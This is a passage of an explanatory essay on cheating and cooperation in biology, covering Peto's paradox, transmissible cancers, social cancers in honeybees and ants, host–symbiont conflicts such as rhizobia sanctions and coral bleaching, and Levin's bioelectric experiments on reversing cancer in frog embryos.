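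Repairing damaged cells avoids some of the harm of killing them. In Tyner's study, mice with overactive p53 had few tumours but died early, apparently because they could not replace the cells they lost. A whale that repairs its cells has fewer to replace, which may help explain its long life.

### Is there still a paradox?

Two groups of researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether Peto's paradox exists, although they used much of the same data. Zachary Compton and colleagues collected 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species for *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) and found that tumours, counting benign and malignant together, were more common in larger species. Malignant tumours alone were also more common in larger species, but only after the researchers adjusted for length of pregnancy, because species with longer pregnancies had less cancer. Tumour prevalence rose by only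 2.1% for every tenfold increase in body mass, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Why Elephants Don’t Get Cancer but Ferrets Do*.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 263 of these species in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*. Earlier studies had mostly compared the proportion of animals with cancer in each species, but Butler and colleagues modelled the number of cancers directly. They argue that proportions underestimate malignancy relative to body size because the amount of malignancy varies so much between species. Larger species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals all had more malignant tumours, and they concluded that the paradox is false.

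Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto never said cancer doesn't increase with body size, and that the puzzle was why the increase is so much smaller than expected from the number of cells. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, makes the same argument.

Butler's own results support the critics on this point. For birds and mammals, they imply that a tenfold increase in body mass comes with about a third more malignant tumours, whereas Peto's formula predicts ten times as many, even if the larger animal lives no longer. Lynch concludes that the paradox is false in the strict sense but true in the looser sense, which is the one that matters for understanding how bodies suppress cancer.

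The groups also disagree about how defences evolved. Butler and colleagues found less cancer than expected in birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly. They estimate that an Asian elephant has the cancer risk of an animal a tenth of its size, and suggest that such lineages evolved better control of cell growth. Compton and colleagues object that this measure of size change counts decreases as well as increases, so it cannot show that evolving a larger body led to better defences.

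Cancer rates in individual species are harder to judge. About 41% of Asian elephants had tumours in each of two datasets, but the share with malignant tumours was 0.4% in one and 14.6% in the other. Most of the animals lived in zoos, and researchers have records for only about 1.3% of vertebrate species.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

Most cancers die with the body they grew in, but the cells of a few can live in other animals. The canine transmissible venereal tumour passes between dogs during mating, and all cases descend from the cells of one dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread a facial tumour by biting one another. Biologists first saw it in 1996, and it has since killed most of the devils in many areas. A second facial tumour with a separate origin appeared in 2014. Clams, mussels and cockles also have transmissible cancers, some of which have crossed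 from one species to another.

The immune system should reject these cells because they come from another animal. In 2013, Hannah Siddle and colleagues reported that cells of the first devil tumour have almost no MHC molecules on their surface. The genes for these molecules were intact but inactive, and an immune signal could switch them on again.

Starting each body from a single egg normally stops cheating cells from passing to the next generation. A transmissible cancer spreads between bodies without going through an egg, so its lineage no longer depends on whether its host reproduces. The *Botryllus* germ cells that take over a neighbouring colony also enter another body, but they still pass to the next generation through eggs and sperm.

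### Honeybees that escape policing

Insect colonies can also develop lineages that evade detection. In 1994, Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues described an Australian honeybee colony in which workers produced many of the males even though a queen was present. Nearly all of these males came from workers with the same father, one of the queen's many mates. This suggested that the workers had inherited the tendency from him.

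Oldroyd's group bred from such bees, which they called *anarchistic*, and produced a line in which many workers lay eggs. Other workers removed these eggs more slowly than they removed ordinary workers' eggs, so the bees were both more willing to lay and better at escaping policing. Anarchistic colonies are very rare in nature, probably partly because colonies with many laying workers get less work done and leave fewer descendants.

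The Cape honeybee of South Africa can do much more damage. Its workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females almost identical to themselves, so one worker can start a lineage of laying workers. In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape colonies north into the range of another subspecies, the savanna honeybee. Cape workers entered the savanna bees' hives and began to lay.

Stephen Martin and colleagues found in 2002 that host workers often fail to remove the invaders' eggs. The invaders produce scents like a queen's and do little work. The host queen usually disappears, and the host workers die without being replaced. The invaders multiply until the colony collapses, and some then move to another hive. Beekeepers lost tens of thousands of colonies to them. Nearly all the invaders belong to one clone, descended from a single worker alive in 1990.

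Oldroyd called the clone a "social cancer" in 2002. Like a cancer, it is a lineage that stops doing its share of the work, reproduces without limit and destroys the group that supports it. It is even more like a transmissible cancer, since it enters each colony from outside and survives the colony's death. Its members are nearly identical to each other and almost unrelated to their hosts, so kin selection does not restrain them from harming the hosts. Beekeeping probably helped the clone spread by keeping many hives close together and moving them around.

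### An ant lineage that does not work

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. All the workers reproduce without mating and share the colony's work. Some colonies also contain larger ants that lay more eggs and do almost no work. Shigeto Dobata and colleagues reported in 2009 that at least some of these ants belong to a separate genetic lineage, which arose within the species. Their cheating is therefore inherited, not just a response to good feeding.

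In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Dobata and Kazuki Tsuji found that the cheaters survived and reproduced better than the workers living with them, but groups of only cheaters produced no offspring. Selection therefore favours the cheaters within groups but works strongly against them between groups.

The lineage can persist only if some members reach new colonies before the old ones fail. Genetic evidence suggests that they do, and Dobata's group has described the lineage as a transmissible social cancer.

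### When workers gain by turning on the queen

Workers can also stop cooperating without a new mutation, because their relatedness to the colony's young can change. When a honeybee colony reproduces by swarming, the old queen leaves with many of the workers, and one of her daughters takes over the nest. Workers still developing at that time will later raise their sister's offspring instead of their mother's.

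If a daughter replaces a queen who had 12 effective mates, a worker's average relatedness to the reigning queen's sons falls from 0.25 to 0.146. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is also 0.146, so she no longer gains in kinship by destroying their eggs. Her relatedness to her own sons is still 0.5.

Michał Woyciechowski and Karolina Kuszewska reported in 2012 that workers reared during the gap between queens become what they called *rebel workers*. Their ovaries had more egg-producing tubes, and the glands that make food for larvae were smaller. They were also more likely to lay eggs, even in a colony with a queen. The conflict is temporary, because the new queen's daughters will again be raising their mother's young.

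In some species, workers kill the queen. Kevin Loope reported in 2015 that in the aerial yellowjacket, a North American wasp whose colonies last for one summer, this was more common where workers were more closely related to one another. When a queen has mated only once, workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to hers, so they gain if workers' sons replace the queen's. Late in the summer they also lose little by killing her, because she has already produced most of the workers the colony will need.

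Workers also kill queens in colonies that last for years, where doing so should be more harmful. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, studied a *Temnothorax* ant whose colonies have one queen that has mated once. Soon after hibernation, workers expelled or killed queens, including unrelated ones. The colonies then had fewer workers and young, but the surviving workers produced sons of their own for several years.

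### Workers turned against their own mother

Some parasitic ants cause a host colony's workers to kill their own queen, even though the workers gain nothing from it. A newly mated queen of these species cannot start a colony alone, so she takes over another species' nest. Biologists knew that such queens often kill the host queen themselves. Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025) describes two species whose queens get the host's workers to kill her.

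The ant keeper Taku Shimada first saw this in a captive colony and described it on a blog in 2021. Another keeper, Yuji Tanaka, observed the second species, and Myrmecological News' *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026) credits the discovery to such patient amateur observation. The takeover has several steps:

1. The parasitic queen acquires the host colony's scent. The researchers arranged this by keeping her overnight with a few host workers and cocoons. Without the scent, the workers would attack her.
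2. She enters the nest, approaches the host queen and sprays her with fluid. A *Lasius orientalis* queen sprayed about 15 times over 20 hours, while a *Lasius umbratus* queen needed only two sprays.
3. The workers attack their mother. In the first species they killed her after four days, and in the second they attacked at once.
4. The workers accept the parasite and raise her young.

The researchers think the fluid is formic acid, which these ants use as a danger signal, but they have not confirmed it. If they are right, the workers are responding to a false alarm as they would to a real threat. Keizo Takasuka, who led the write-up, told Science News (*This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*) that this is the first known case in which a third party benefits when workers kill their mother.

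The workers lose almost everything in evolutionary terms, because their mother can no longer produce siblings and they spend the rest of their lives raising unrelated ants.

### Five kinds of failure

The categories in this table overlap. The Cape honeybee clone, for example, invades from outside but also evades detection and passes on its cheating.

| Failure | In bodies | In colonies |
|---|---|---|
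| Inherited cheating | Mutant cells pass on mutations that help them spread | A *Pristomyrmex* lineage lays many eggs and hardly works |
| Evasion of detection | Tumour cells lose the MHC molecules that would expose them to T cells | Anarchistic honeybees lay eggs that other workers are slow to remove |
| Capture of the police | Tumours attract regulatory T cells, which restrain killer T cells | Parasitic *Lasius* queens cause workers to kill their own queen |
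| Loss of the common interest | A transmissible cancer no longer depends on its host's survival or reproduction | Honeybee workers reared after swarming gain less by helping the new queen |
| Invasion from outside | Devil facial tumours spread through bites | Cape honeybee workers enter and destroy other colonies |

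## What holds partners of different species together?

Partners of different species have a relatedness of zero, so kin selection never favours an act that reduces the actor's fitness and benefits only the partner. Each partner keeps helping only if its own lineage benefits in return or the other can force it to help.

Relatedness still matters among the *symbionts*, the organisms that live in or on a host. A host often carries many symbionts, and if they are close relatives, one that helps the host also helps its kin. In the models in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, how closely symbionts were related largely determined how much they cooperated. *Vertical transmission*, in which hosts pass symbionts to their offspring, favoured cooperation mainly by keeping relatives together. A bottleneck, in which only a few symbionts infect each new host, can do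 the same.

### Shared reproduction and dependence

Vertical transmission also ties the partners' reproduction together, because symbionts that can't leave their host's family die out if the family does. With *horizontal transmission*, symbionts move between unrelated hosts, so they can exploit one host and then spread to others.

Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled how strongly competition among symbionts favours selfishness. In the simplest case, selfishness helps a symbiont outcompete others but has no effect on the host. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the proportion of genetic sites with the selfish variant settles at

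1/(1 + *e*<sup>−2*β*(*K* + 2*Nm*)</sup>)

where *β* is the advantage of a selfish variant, *K* the number of symbionts per host, *N* the number of hosts and *m* the chance that a host picks up an outside symbiont in each generation. Suppose *β* is 0.001 and each host has 100 symbionts. With no transfer between hosts, selfish variants occupy 55% of the sites, close to the 50% expected by chance. If there are a million hosts and just one in a thousand picks up an outsider each generation, the figure is 98.5%.

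Selection between hosts works against selfish symbionts that harm their hosts. Even so, Lynch and colleagues found that conditions usually favour exploitation by the symbiont. Strict vertical transmission can align the partners' interests, but only if the host population is large enough.

Partners can also come to need each other without either being better off. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls such relationships addictive, because the symbiont creates a need the host did not have before. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* mentions a case in which researchers infected cells with parasitic bacteria, and several years later the cells depended on them.

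Partners can depend on each other without reproducing together. Fig trees need fig wasps to pollinate them, and the wasps need figs to develop in, but the two reproduce separately. Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, modelled how dependence and synchronised reproduction evolve when one partner lives inside the other. In their model, dependence evolved faster, and either could remain partial, which may help explain why few partners merge into a single organism.

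### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

The mitochondrion is the best-known case of such a merger, and *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether humans could be heading for another. Oborník (2019), in *In the beginning was the word*, describes the main changes, some of which probably overlapped:

1. More than 1.5 billion years ago, a bacterium entered a larger cell. The cell may have swallowed it as food and failed to digest it, or the bacterium may have invaded as a parasite, as some of its living relatives do.
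2. The bacterium lost many of its genes, including ones it no longer needed inside a host.
3. Other bacterial genes moved into the host's DNA, which is now in the nucleus. The host began to make the proteins these genes encode, and short tags on the proteins directed them back into the bacterium.
4. The bacterium lost the ability to reproduce alone. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes and import more than a thousand kinds of protein, including those that copy their DNA.

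The host became dependent too, since mitochondria supply most of its energy. This dependence is very hard to undo, but at least one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, has lost its mitochondria completely.

Mitochondria can still compete with one another. A cell contains many of them, and a variant that copies itself faster could spread even if it supplied less energy. For example, baker's yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, and in some crosses defective mitochondrial DNA takes over in nearly all the offspring.

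In most animals and plants, only the mother passes on mitochondria. A harmful variant therefore can't enter new families through mating, and it declines if the females that carry it leave fewer daughters. Bourke considers one-parent inheritance the solution to the conflict between nuclear and mitochondrial genes. According to Ågren and Clark, many biologists still think it evolved to prevent competition among mitochondria, but others dispute this.

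### Mitochondrial genes that stop plants making pollen

Inheritance through the mother creates a different conflict. Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen, but their mitochondria usually pass only through seeds. The English botanist Dan Lewis pointed out in 1941 that mitochondrial genes could therefore gain by making a plant female.

Suppose a plant that stops making pollen can use the saved resources to produce 110 seeds instead of 100. Its mitochondria then reach 10% more seeds. A nuclear gene that used to reach about 50 of the plant's own seeds, and another 50 that its pollen fertilised on other plants, now reaches only about 55.

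Mitochondrial genes that stop plants from making pollen, an effect called *cytoplasmic male sterility*, are widespread. According to *How did a duplicated gene copy evolve into a restorer-of-fertility gene*, these genes consist of fragments of ordinary mitochondrial genes, sequences of unknown origin, or both. Their structure differs between species, which suggests that they evolved many times.

As female plants spread, pollen becomes scarce, and any plant that can still make it fertilises more seeds. Selection then favours nuclear *restorer* genes, which bring back pollen production. *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus* explains that most restorers reduce the output of the mitochondrial gene by acting on its RNA. Each restorer works only against a particular kind of sterility, so a new mitochondrial gene can restart the conflict.

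A sterility gene and its restorer can both spread to every plant in a population, which then looks normal. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* notes that the sterility reappears only in crosses with plants that lack the restorer. Plant breeders use these genes to produce hybrid crops, because a plant without pollen cannot fertilise itself.

### Soybeans and bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen

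Peas, soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria *fix* nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into ammonia that the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon compounds from photosynthesis. Each new plant picks up its rhizobia from the soil, usually several strains at once. A strain that fixes less nitrogen can put more energy into its own growth while the other strains keep the plant healthy.

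Plants could avoid this problem by choosing good partners at the start, but *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* found that peas could not tell a non-fixing mutant from an otherwise identical fixing strain before nodules formed. The alternative is to cut support to poor partners afterwards, which biologists call *sanctions*.

In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested for sanctions by forcing soybean rhizobia to cheat. They replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen, leaving only a trace of nitrogen, which reduced fixation to an estimated 1% of normal. Control nodules received ordinary air and contained the same strain, so genetic differences could not explain the results. The team compared the two treatments between whole plants, between halves of the same plant's roots, and between single nodules on the same plant.

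The bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. The nodules contained fewer of them in all three comparisons, and in the first two, about half as many escaped into the surrounding sand or water. The comparisons within one plant are the most convincing, because a shortage of nitrogen in the whole plant would have affected both groups.

The bacteria were probably not short of nitrogen either. Kiers and colleagues estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have given the bacteria enough nitrogen to quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules. Within two days, less oxygen was entering the non-fixing nodules, so the plants seem to impose sanctions at least partly by restricting oxygen.

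### How precise are the sanctions?

In a later experiment, Kiers (2006) set nitrogen fixation at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of its potential. Bacteria that fixed more had higher fitness, which suggests that partial cheating leads to partial sanctions. Sanctions were more severe when the plants also received nitrogen fertiliser.

Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that sanctions also depend on what other bacteria the plant has. They gave each pea plant two of three strains: one that fixed nitrogen normally, one that fixed about 30% as much, and one that fixed none. Nodules with the 30% strain contained far fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant's other strain was the normal one than when it was the one that fixed none.

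When a normal and a non-fixing strain shared a nodule, peas were much less precise and reduced support to the whole nodule. The two strains had similar numbers of nitrogen-fixing cells, but these cells cannot reproduce in peas. Only a strain's other cells can leave descendants, and the non-fixing strain had more of those. Underwood and colleagues argue that sharing a nodule is still not a very effective way to cheat, because the whole nodule gets less support. But the cheat does gain an advantage over the strain it shares the nodule with, and *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* found a similar advantage in another species of rhizobium.

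Sanctions in peas also take time to work. After 28 days, the cells that can reproduce were smaller in sanctioned nodules, but there were no fewer of them. Earlier work found that their numbers had collapsed by day 56, so a strain may lose little if its cells reach the soil before then.

Some rhizobia can interfere with the plant's response. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that strains disrupting the plant hormone ethylene accumulate more resources in their nodules.

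Even imperfect sanctions may make the bacteria more helpful over time. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes an experiment in which the more helpful of the starting strains quickly became more common on all five plant lines tested. But the outcome is less reliable in the wild. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (2020), the rhizobia of one Californian wildflower have stopped cooperating several times.

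### When corals lose their algae

Reef-building corals get most of their energy from single-celled algae that live in their tissue and photosynthesise. Wiedenmann, D'Angelo and colleagues (2023) kept ten coral species for more than six months in water filtered to remove food (*Reef-building corals farm and feed on their photosynthetic symbionts*). The corals' living surface roughly tripled where the water contained plenty of dissolved nitrate and phosphate, which the algae can absorb but the corals can't.

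The algae were multiplying by about 4.2% a day, and the corals expelled only 0.02% of them. The density of the algae stayed constant, so the researchers inferred that the corals were digesting about 3.5% a day. This estimate fits an earlier study of wild corals, which found that 3.8% of the algae in their tissue were breaking down. In water low in nutrients, the algae divided more slowly than the corals digested them. The corals kept growing for about four weeks, but by around day 50 they had lost more than half their algae and turned pale.

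Corals can also lose their algae, or the algae can lose their pigment, when the water is just 1–2°C above the usual summer maximum. This is called *bleaching*. Biologists have mostly thought that overheated algae produce harmful forms of oxygen, which trigger an immune response in the coral.

*Destabilization of mutualistic interactions shapes the early heat stress response* (Marangon, Rädecker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when corals overheat, the exchange of nutrients with their algae may fail first. A shortage of nitrogen normally limits the algae's growth, so they release the sugar they can't use to the coral. Heat makes the coral use more energy and produce more ammonium, a source of nitrogen. The algae can then grow more and keep the sugar when the coral needs it.

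Marangon and colleagues gradually warmed pieces of one coral species from 28 to 32°C over 56 days. Early on, under mild heat stress, the algae already supplied too little sugar to meet the corals' needs. The researchers estimated this from oxygen measurements rather than by tracking the sugar. *Heterotrophy promotes the re-establishment of photosynthate translocation in a symbiotic coral* tracked carbon in another species and found that heat-stressed algae kept more of it and passed less to the coral. Feeding the corals helped restore the exchange.

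Bleached corals can recover, but many starve or fail to reproduce. Xinhua's *Marine heatwaves leave coral reefs less time to recover* (2026) reports that major bleaching events used to come about once a decade but have come every five or six years since 2010. Many corals need at least five years just to mature.

### Domestication or partnership?

Wiedenmann and colleagues describe corals as farming their algae, and Oborník compares the origin of mitochondria to the domestication of animals. People first hunted wild animals and later kept some of them, and eventually each side depended on the other. This comparison assumes that the host was in charge, but Oborník suggests that if the bacterium invaded, the host may be the domesticated partner. The bacterium's descendants are abundant, with at least 3,000 trillion mitochondria in a human body, but this doesn't show which partner was domesticated,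 because domesticated animals such as chickens are abundant too.

Researchers can more easily tell who benefits from a partnership when both partners can still live alone. In 2016, Chris Lowe and colleagues compared *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, and its algae growing together and apart. Algae helped the hosts in bright light and harmed them in the dark, and the team found no conditions in which both partners benefited. Hosts carried the fewest algae in bright light, apparently because the hosts controlled the numbers. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) argues that many microbial partnerships began with a host exploiting its symbiont, and that mutual benefit evolved later.

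In other unions, the symbiont influences the host's reproduction. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that passes from mother to offspring in many insects, can kill embryos when an infected male mates with an uninfected female. Infected females can reproduce with either kind of male, so they leave more offspring and the bacterium spreads. But Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, caution that biologists often assume, without measuring, that such manipulation harms hosts. They also note that these bacteria have to benefit their hosts in some other way to start spreading.

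The relationship between corals and their algae is closer to domestication than partnership, since the coral limits the algae's numbers and eats the surplus. "Domestication" fits legumes less well, because their rhizobia also live and reproduce in the soil, where the plant has much less control over them. Mitochondria are harder to classify because nuclear genes control how they copy their DNA, but in plants, mitochondrial genes can still shut down pollen production until a nuclear gene evolves that restores it.

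## Can a cancerous cell be brought back into the body's order?

Some cancerous cells behave normally again when their surroundings change, but others carry genetic damage that makes them cancerous again later. Bodies mostly deal with abnormal cells by killing or expelling them. The biologist Michael Levin thinks doctors could instead reconnect many of these cells to the signals that keep healthy cells in order.

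### Levin's theory of the self

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Levin points out that groups of cells can correct large errors. If researchers disturb a tadpole so that its eyes and jaws are in the wrong places, these organs move along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog face, and then stop. A tail grafted onto a salamander's side slowly turns into a limb. No single cell is big enough to measure a face or a limb, so Levin argues that the cells pursue these shapes as a shared goal.

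Levin uses "goal" to mean a state that a system keeps acting to reach, as an engineer might when describing a thermostat. A system's *cognitive light cone* is the limit, in space and time, of the events it can measure and try to affect. A tick's is tiny, a dog's covers its surroundings but not next month or the next town, and a person's can cover decades and the whole planet. A lone cell can regulate only itself and what is next to it, but cells that exchange signals can regulate something as large as an organ.

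Many of these signals are electrical. A cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside negative. *The electrical tumor microenvironment* (2026) gives typical ranges of −40 to −100 millivolts for mature cells and 0 to −40 millivolts for most cancer cells. A cell *depolarises* when its voltage moves towards zero and *hyperpolarises* when it becomes more negative. Neighbouring cells also exchange ions and small molecules through *gap junctions*, channels that lead directly from one cell into the next.

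According to Levin, a cell becomes cancerous when it loses contact with this network. Its light cone shrinks in space to its own surface, and in time from the decades over which cells maintain a body to perhaps the year it takes a tumour to kill its host. Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, write that the cell then treats the rest of the body as "external environment". On this view, healthy cells are as selfish as cancer cells but work for a larger self.

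### Where the two accounts disagree

If cancer is somatic evolution, it starts with a mutation that helps a cell's descendants outcompete their neighbours. This partly answers a different question from Levin's, since kin selection explains why cells evolved to work for the body, while he asks what keeps them doing so from day to day. Both accounts can be true of the same tumour if a mutation disconnects a cell and selection then spreads its descendants.

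Levin and biologists who study somatic evolution disagree about how much mutations matter. *Bioelectrical approaches to cancer* (2021) suggests that cancer may be a disorder of communication between cells, and not necessarily the result of faulty genes. Levin therefore predicts that disrupting communication should make genetically normal cells cancerous, and that restoring it should suppress cancer in cells with an active cancer gene. The first prediction is more distinctive, because biologists who study somatic evolution already accept that mutant cells can behave normally. Martincorena and colleagues found cancer mutations throughout healthy tissue.

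*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* also argues that if cancer came mainly from genetic damage, animals that regrow lost parts should be especially prone to it, because they have many unspecialised, dividing cells. Yet two such animals, salamanders and planarian flatworms, resist cancer. This is weak evidence against the evolutionary account, because selection should have given such animals better defences, as it seems to have done in whales.

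### Changing the voltage in tadpoles

Levin and his student Brook Chernet tested the second prediction in embryos of the African clawed frog. They injected the embryos with RNA copies of human cancer genes, which caused tumour-like growths. *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter* (Chernet and Levin, 2013) reports that cells at these sites were depolarised before any growth was visible. Adding ion channels that hyperpolarised the cells reduced the number of growths. Medical Xpress' *Bioelectric signals can be used to detect early cancer* (2013) reports that a chloride channel and a potassium channel both worked, which suggests the voltage matters more than the particular ion.

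Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, then changed the voltage of cells far from the growth. They injected a cancer gene into one cell of a 16-cell embryo and a potassium channel into a distant cell. Cancer genes alone caused growths in up to half of the embryos. Like tumours, these growths had more dividing cells than normal tissue, a shortage of oxygen and white blood cells gathered around them. Hyperpolarising distant cells reduced the share of embryos that developed growths, even though the cells given the cancer gene still made its protein.

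In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) used proteins that move ions across the cell membrane when exposed to light, so they could choose when to change the voltage.

| Cancer gene | How the researchers hyperpolarised cells | Reduction in embryos with growths |
|---|---|---|
| *Xrel3* | Potassium channel in distant cells | 35% or 39% (the paper gives both) |
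| *Gli1* | Potassium channel in distant cells | 29% |
| *KRAS* | Extra chloride in the water | 37.5% |
| *KRAS* | Light-driven pump in the cells with the cancer gene | 32% |
| *KRAS* | Light-gated channel in the cells with the cancer gene | 31% |

These are relative reductions. If 35 of every 100 embryos would otherwise have had growths, a reduction of 32% leaves about 24.

The researchers also waited until growths had formed before switching on the light. Growths then disappeared in 31% more embryos than in a group kept without the light. Three drugs developed against human cancers made no difference.

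Evidence also supports Levin's first prediction. *Beyond Neurons* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers depolarised certain cells in frog embryos without damaging DNA or adding a cancer gene. Pigment cells elsewhere in the body multiplied and invaded the blood vessels and brain, much like a spreading melanoma. Depolarising cells in the head affected even pigment cells in the tail. But the effect depends on the chemical messenger serotonin, so the pigment cells may have been responding to a misleading signal rather than losing contact with the body. In that case, they were more like the ant workers that attack their own queen than like cells whose light cone has shrunk.

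### How far do the tadpole results go?

Changing the voltage clearly affects whether these growths form, but most of the embryos that would have developed them still did. One reason may be that Chernet and Levin had to keep the doses low to avoid disturbing normal development. They counted growths in embryos and young tadpoles, so they could not tell whether the cells would have become cancerous again in an adult. They had not tested mammals, where the light-gated channel could have the opposite effect. It hyperpolarises frog embryos because they live in water with very little salt, but it depolarises mammalian nerve cells.

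It is also unclear how the voltage acts. Chernet and Levin think it affects the supply of butyrate, a substance made by bacteria that can stop cells from dividing. Consistent with this, antibiotics against these bacteria increased the number of embryos with growths by 26–32%. Butyrate works by inhibiting an enzyme called HDAC1, so disabling the enzyme directly should have reduced growths, but growths became 36% more common when the researchers disabled it in distant cells.

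*Systemic Mechanisms of Ionic Regulation in Carcinogenesis* (2025) points to a simpler explanation for some of the *KRAS* results. The K-Ras protein has to cluster at the cell membrane to send strong growth signals, and hyperpolarisation breaks up the clusters. Changing the voltage may therefore have weakened the cancer gene's effect without reconnecting the cell to anything. This explanation does not easily account for why changing the voltage of distant cells helped, or why the method worked with two other cancer genes.

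Levin's own laboratory produced the result that fits his theory least well. If disconnection causes cancer, blocking gap junctions should produce more growths. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, found the opposite. With *KRAS* alone, 35% of embryos developed growths. Blocking gap junctions on the same side of the embryo as the cancer gene reduced the share to about 28%, and blocking them on the opposite side reduced it to about 19%. Adding junctions on the opposite side or throughout the embryo raised it by 6 to 11 percentage points. The growths were also still connected to normal tissue, since a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions spread from the growths into that tissue in all five embryos tested.

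Chernet and colleagues suggest that the two sides of an embryo send each other signals that restrain growth, and that a side with blocked junctions sends a stronger signal. They chose the model's assumptions to fit these results, but the model also correctly predicted that blocking junctions would matter more across the left–right axis than between back and belly. In other animals, the evidence is mixed on whether communication through gap junctions suppresses cancer. Mice that lacked one gap-junction protein had 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours, but some breast cancers and melanomas use gap junctions to spread.

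### Cancer cells that joined normal embryos

The idea that a cancer cell can return to normal is much older than the voltage experiments. *Is Cancer Reversible?* (2023) traces it to 1907, when the Swiss pathologist Max Askanazy saw an ovarian teratocarcinoma revert without treatment. Teratocarcinomas are tumours that contain cells similar to those of an early embryo.

In 1975, Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected mouse teratocarcinoma cells into early mouse embryos, which developed into normal mice. Kim (2020), in *Cellular reprogramming to model and study epigenetic alterations in cancer*, notes that descendants of the tumour cells were present in many unrelated tissues. These cells were using genes that had been inactive in the tumour. Ralph Brinster had reported a similar result in 1974. Illmensee later faced allegations of fraud, but according to *Tinkering with genes and embryos*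 (2020), these concerned his 1981 claim to have cloned mice.

Teratocarcinoma cells are an easy case, because they already resemble embryonic cells and the ones Mintz and Illmensee used had normal chromosomes. *A Period of Grace* (Einhorn and Ernberg, 2026) reviews experiments with other cancers. Human melanoma cells survived and divided in zebrafish embryos without forming tumours, but they scattered between the fish's cells instead of joining its organs. When researchers injected leukaemia cells into mouse embryos on the tenth day of pregnancy, the mice grew up apparently healthy, and some of their white blood cells carried a marker from the leukaemia. Injections at other times did not have this result.

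Einhorn and Ernberg think embryos suppress cancer most strongly while organs are forming. Radiation and cancer-causing chemicals cause malformations in early animal embryos but rarely cancer, even when researchers follow the animals for life. Something similar may happen in infants with neuroblastoma, a cancer of developing nerve tissue. Their tumours sometimes die off or mature into a benign form without treatment, which almost never happens after the age of two.

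### Cells that relapse

Mutations rarely reverse, and *Mutation or not, what directly establishes a neoplastic state* (2022) notes that human cancers seldom disappear on their own. A cell can behave normally for a while and still carry the damage that made it cancerous.

Konrad Hochedlinger and colleagues put nuclei from mouse melanoma cells into eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. They grew stem cells from the resulting embryos and injected them into normal embryos. The injected cells formed many kinds of healthy tissue, but the mice later developed melanomas, and a third of them also developed a muscle cancer. Einhorn and Ernberg emphasise that most of the tissue was normal, and Kim focuses on the relapse. Both are right, because the egg had reset the chemical marks that control which genes are active but had not repaired the mutations.

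The same mutation can be harmless in one type of cell and dangerous in another. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers turned human brain-tumour cells into stem cells, then made some develop towards brain tissue and others towards cartilage. When transplanted into animals, the brain-type cells formed invasive tumours and the cartilage-type cells formed benign ones. Changing what a cancerous cell becomes may therefore control it even when its mutations remain.

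### Do cells have goals?

Some philosophers, including Fred Adams, object to describing bacteria and plants as having cognition, because a system can process information without having thoughts or concepts. Levin's thermostat-like definition of "goal" avoids this objection but also weakens the claim. In the tadpole experiments, researchers measured voltages and counted growths. They did not measure a light cone, and biologists can describe the results without mentioning goals.

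Levin replies that a metaphor should be judged by whether it leads to better predictions and control. By that standard the record is mixed. His theory encouraged researchers to look for long-distance effects, which they found, but the gap-junction results surprised them.

Tumours also seem hard to reconcile with the theory that a cancer cell's self ends at its own surface, because their cells recruit blood vessels and immune cells. Moreddu and Levin interpret a tumour as an attempt by its cells to become multicellular again. But if the theory fits both isolated and cooperating cells, it is harder to test.

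### Restore or remove?

The clearest success in patients is the treatment of acute promyelocytic leukaemia, in which a faulty fused gene stops white blood cells from maturing. Two drugs, all-trans retinoic acid and arsenic trioxide, make the cells mature by acting on the faulty protein inside them. The treatment therefore repairs the cells more than their surroundings, but it also removes them, since they die soon after maturing.

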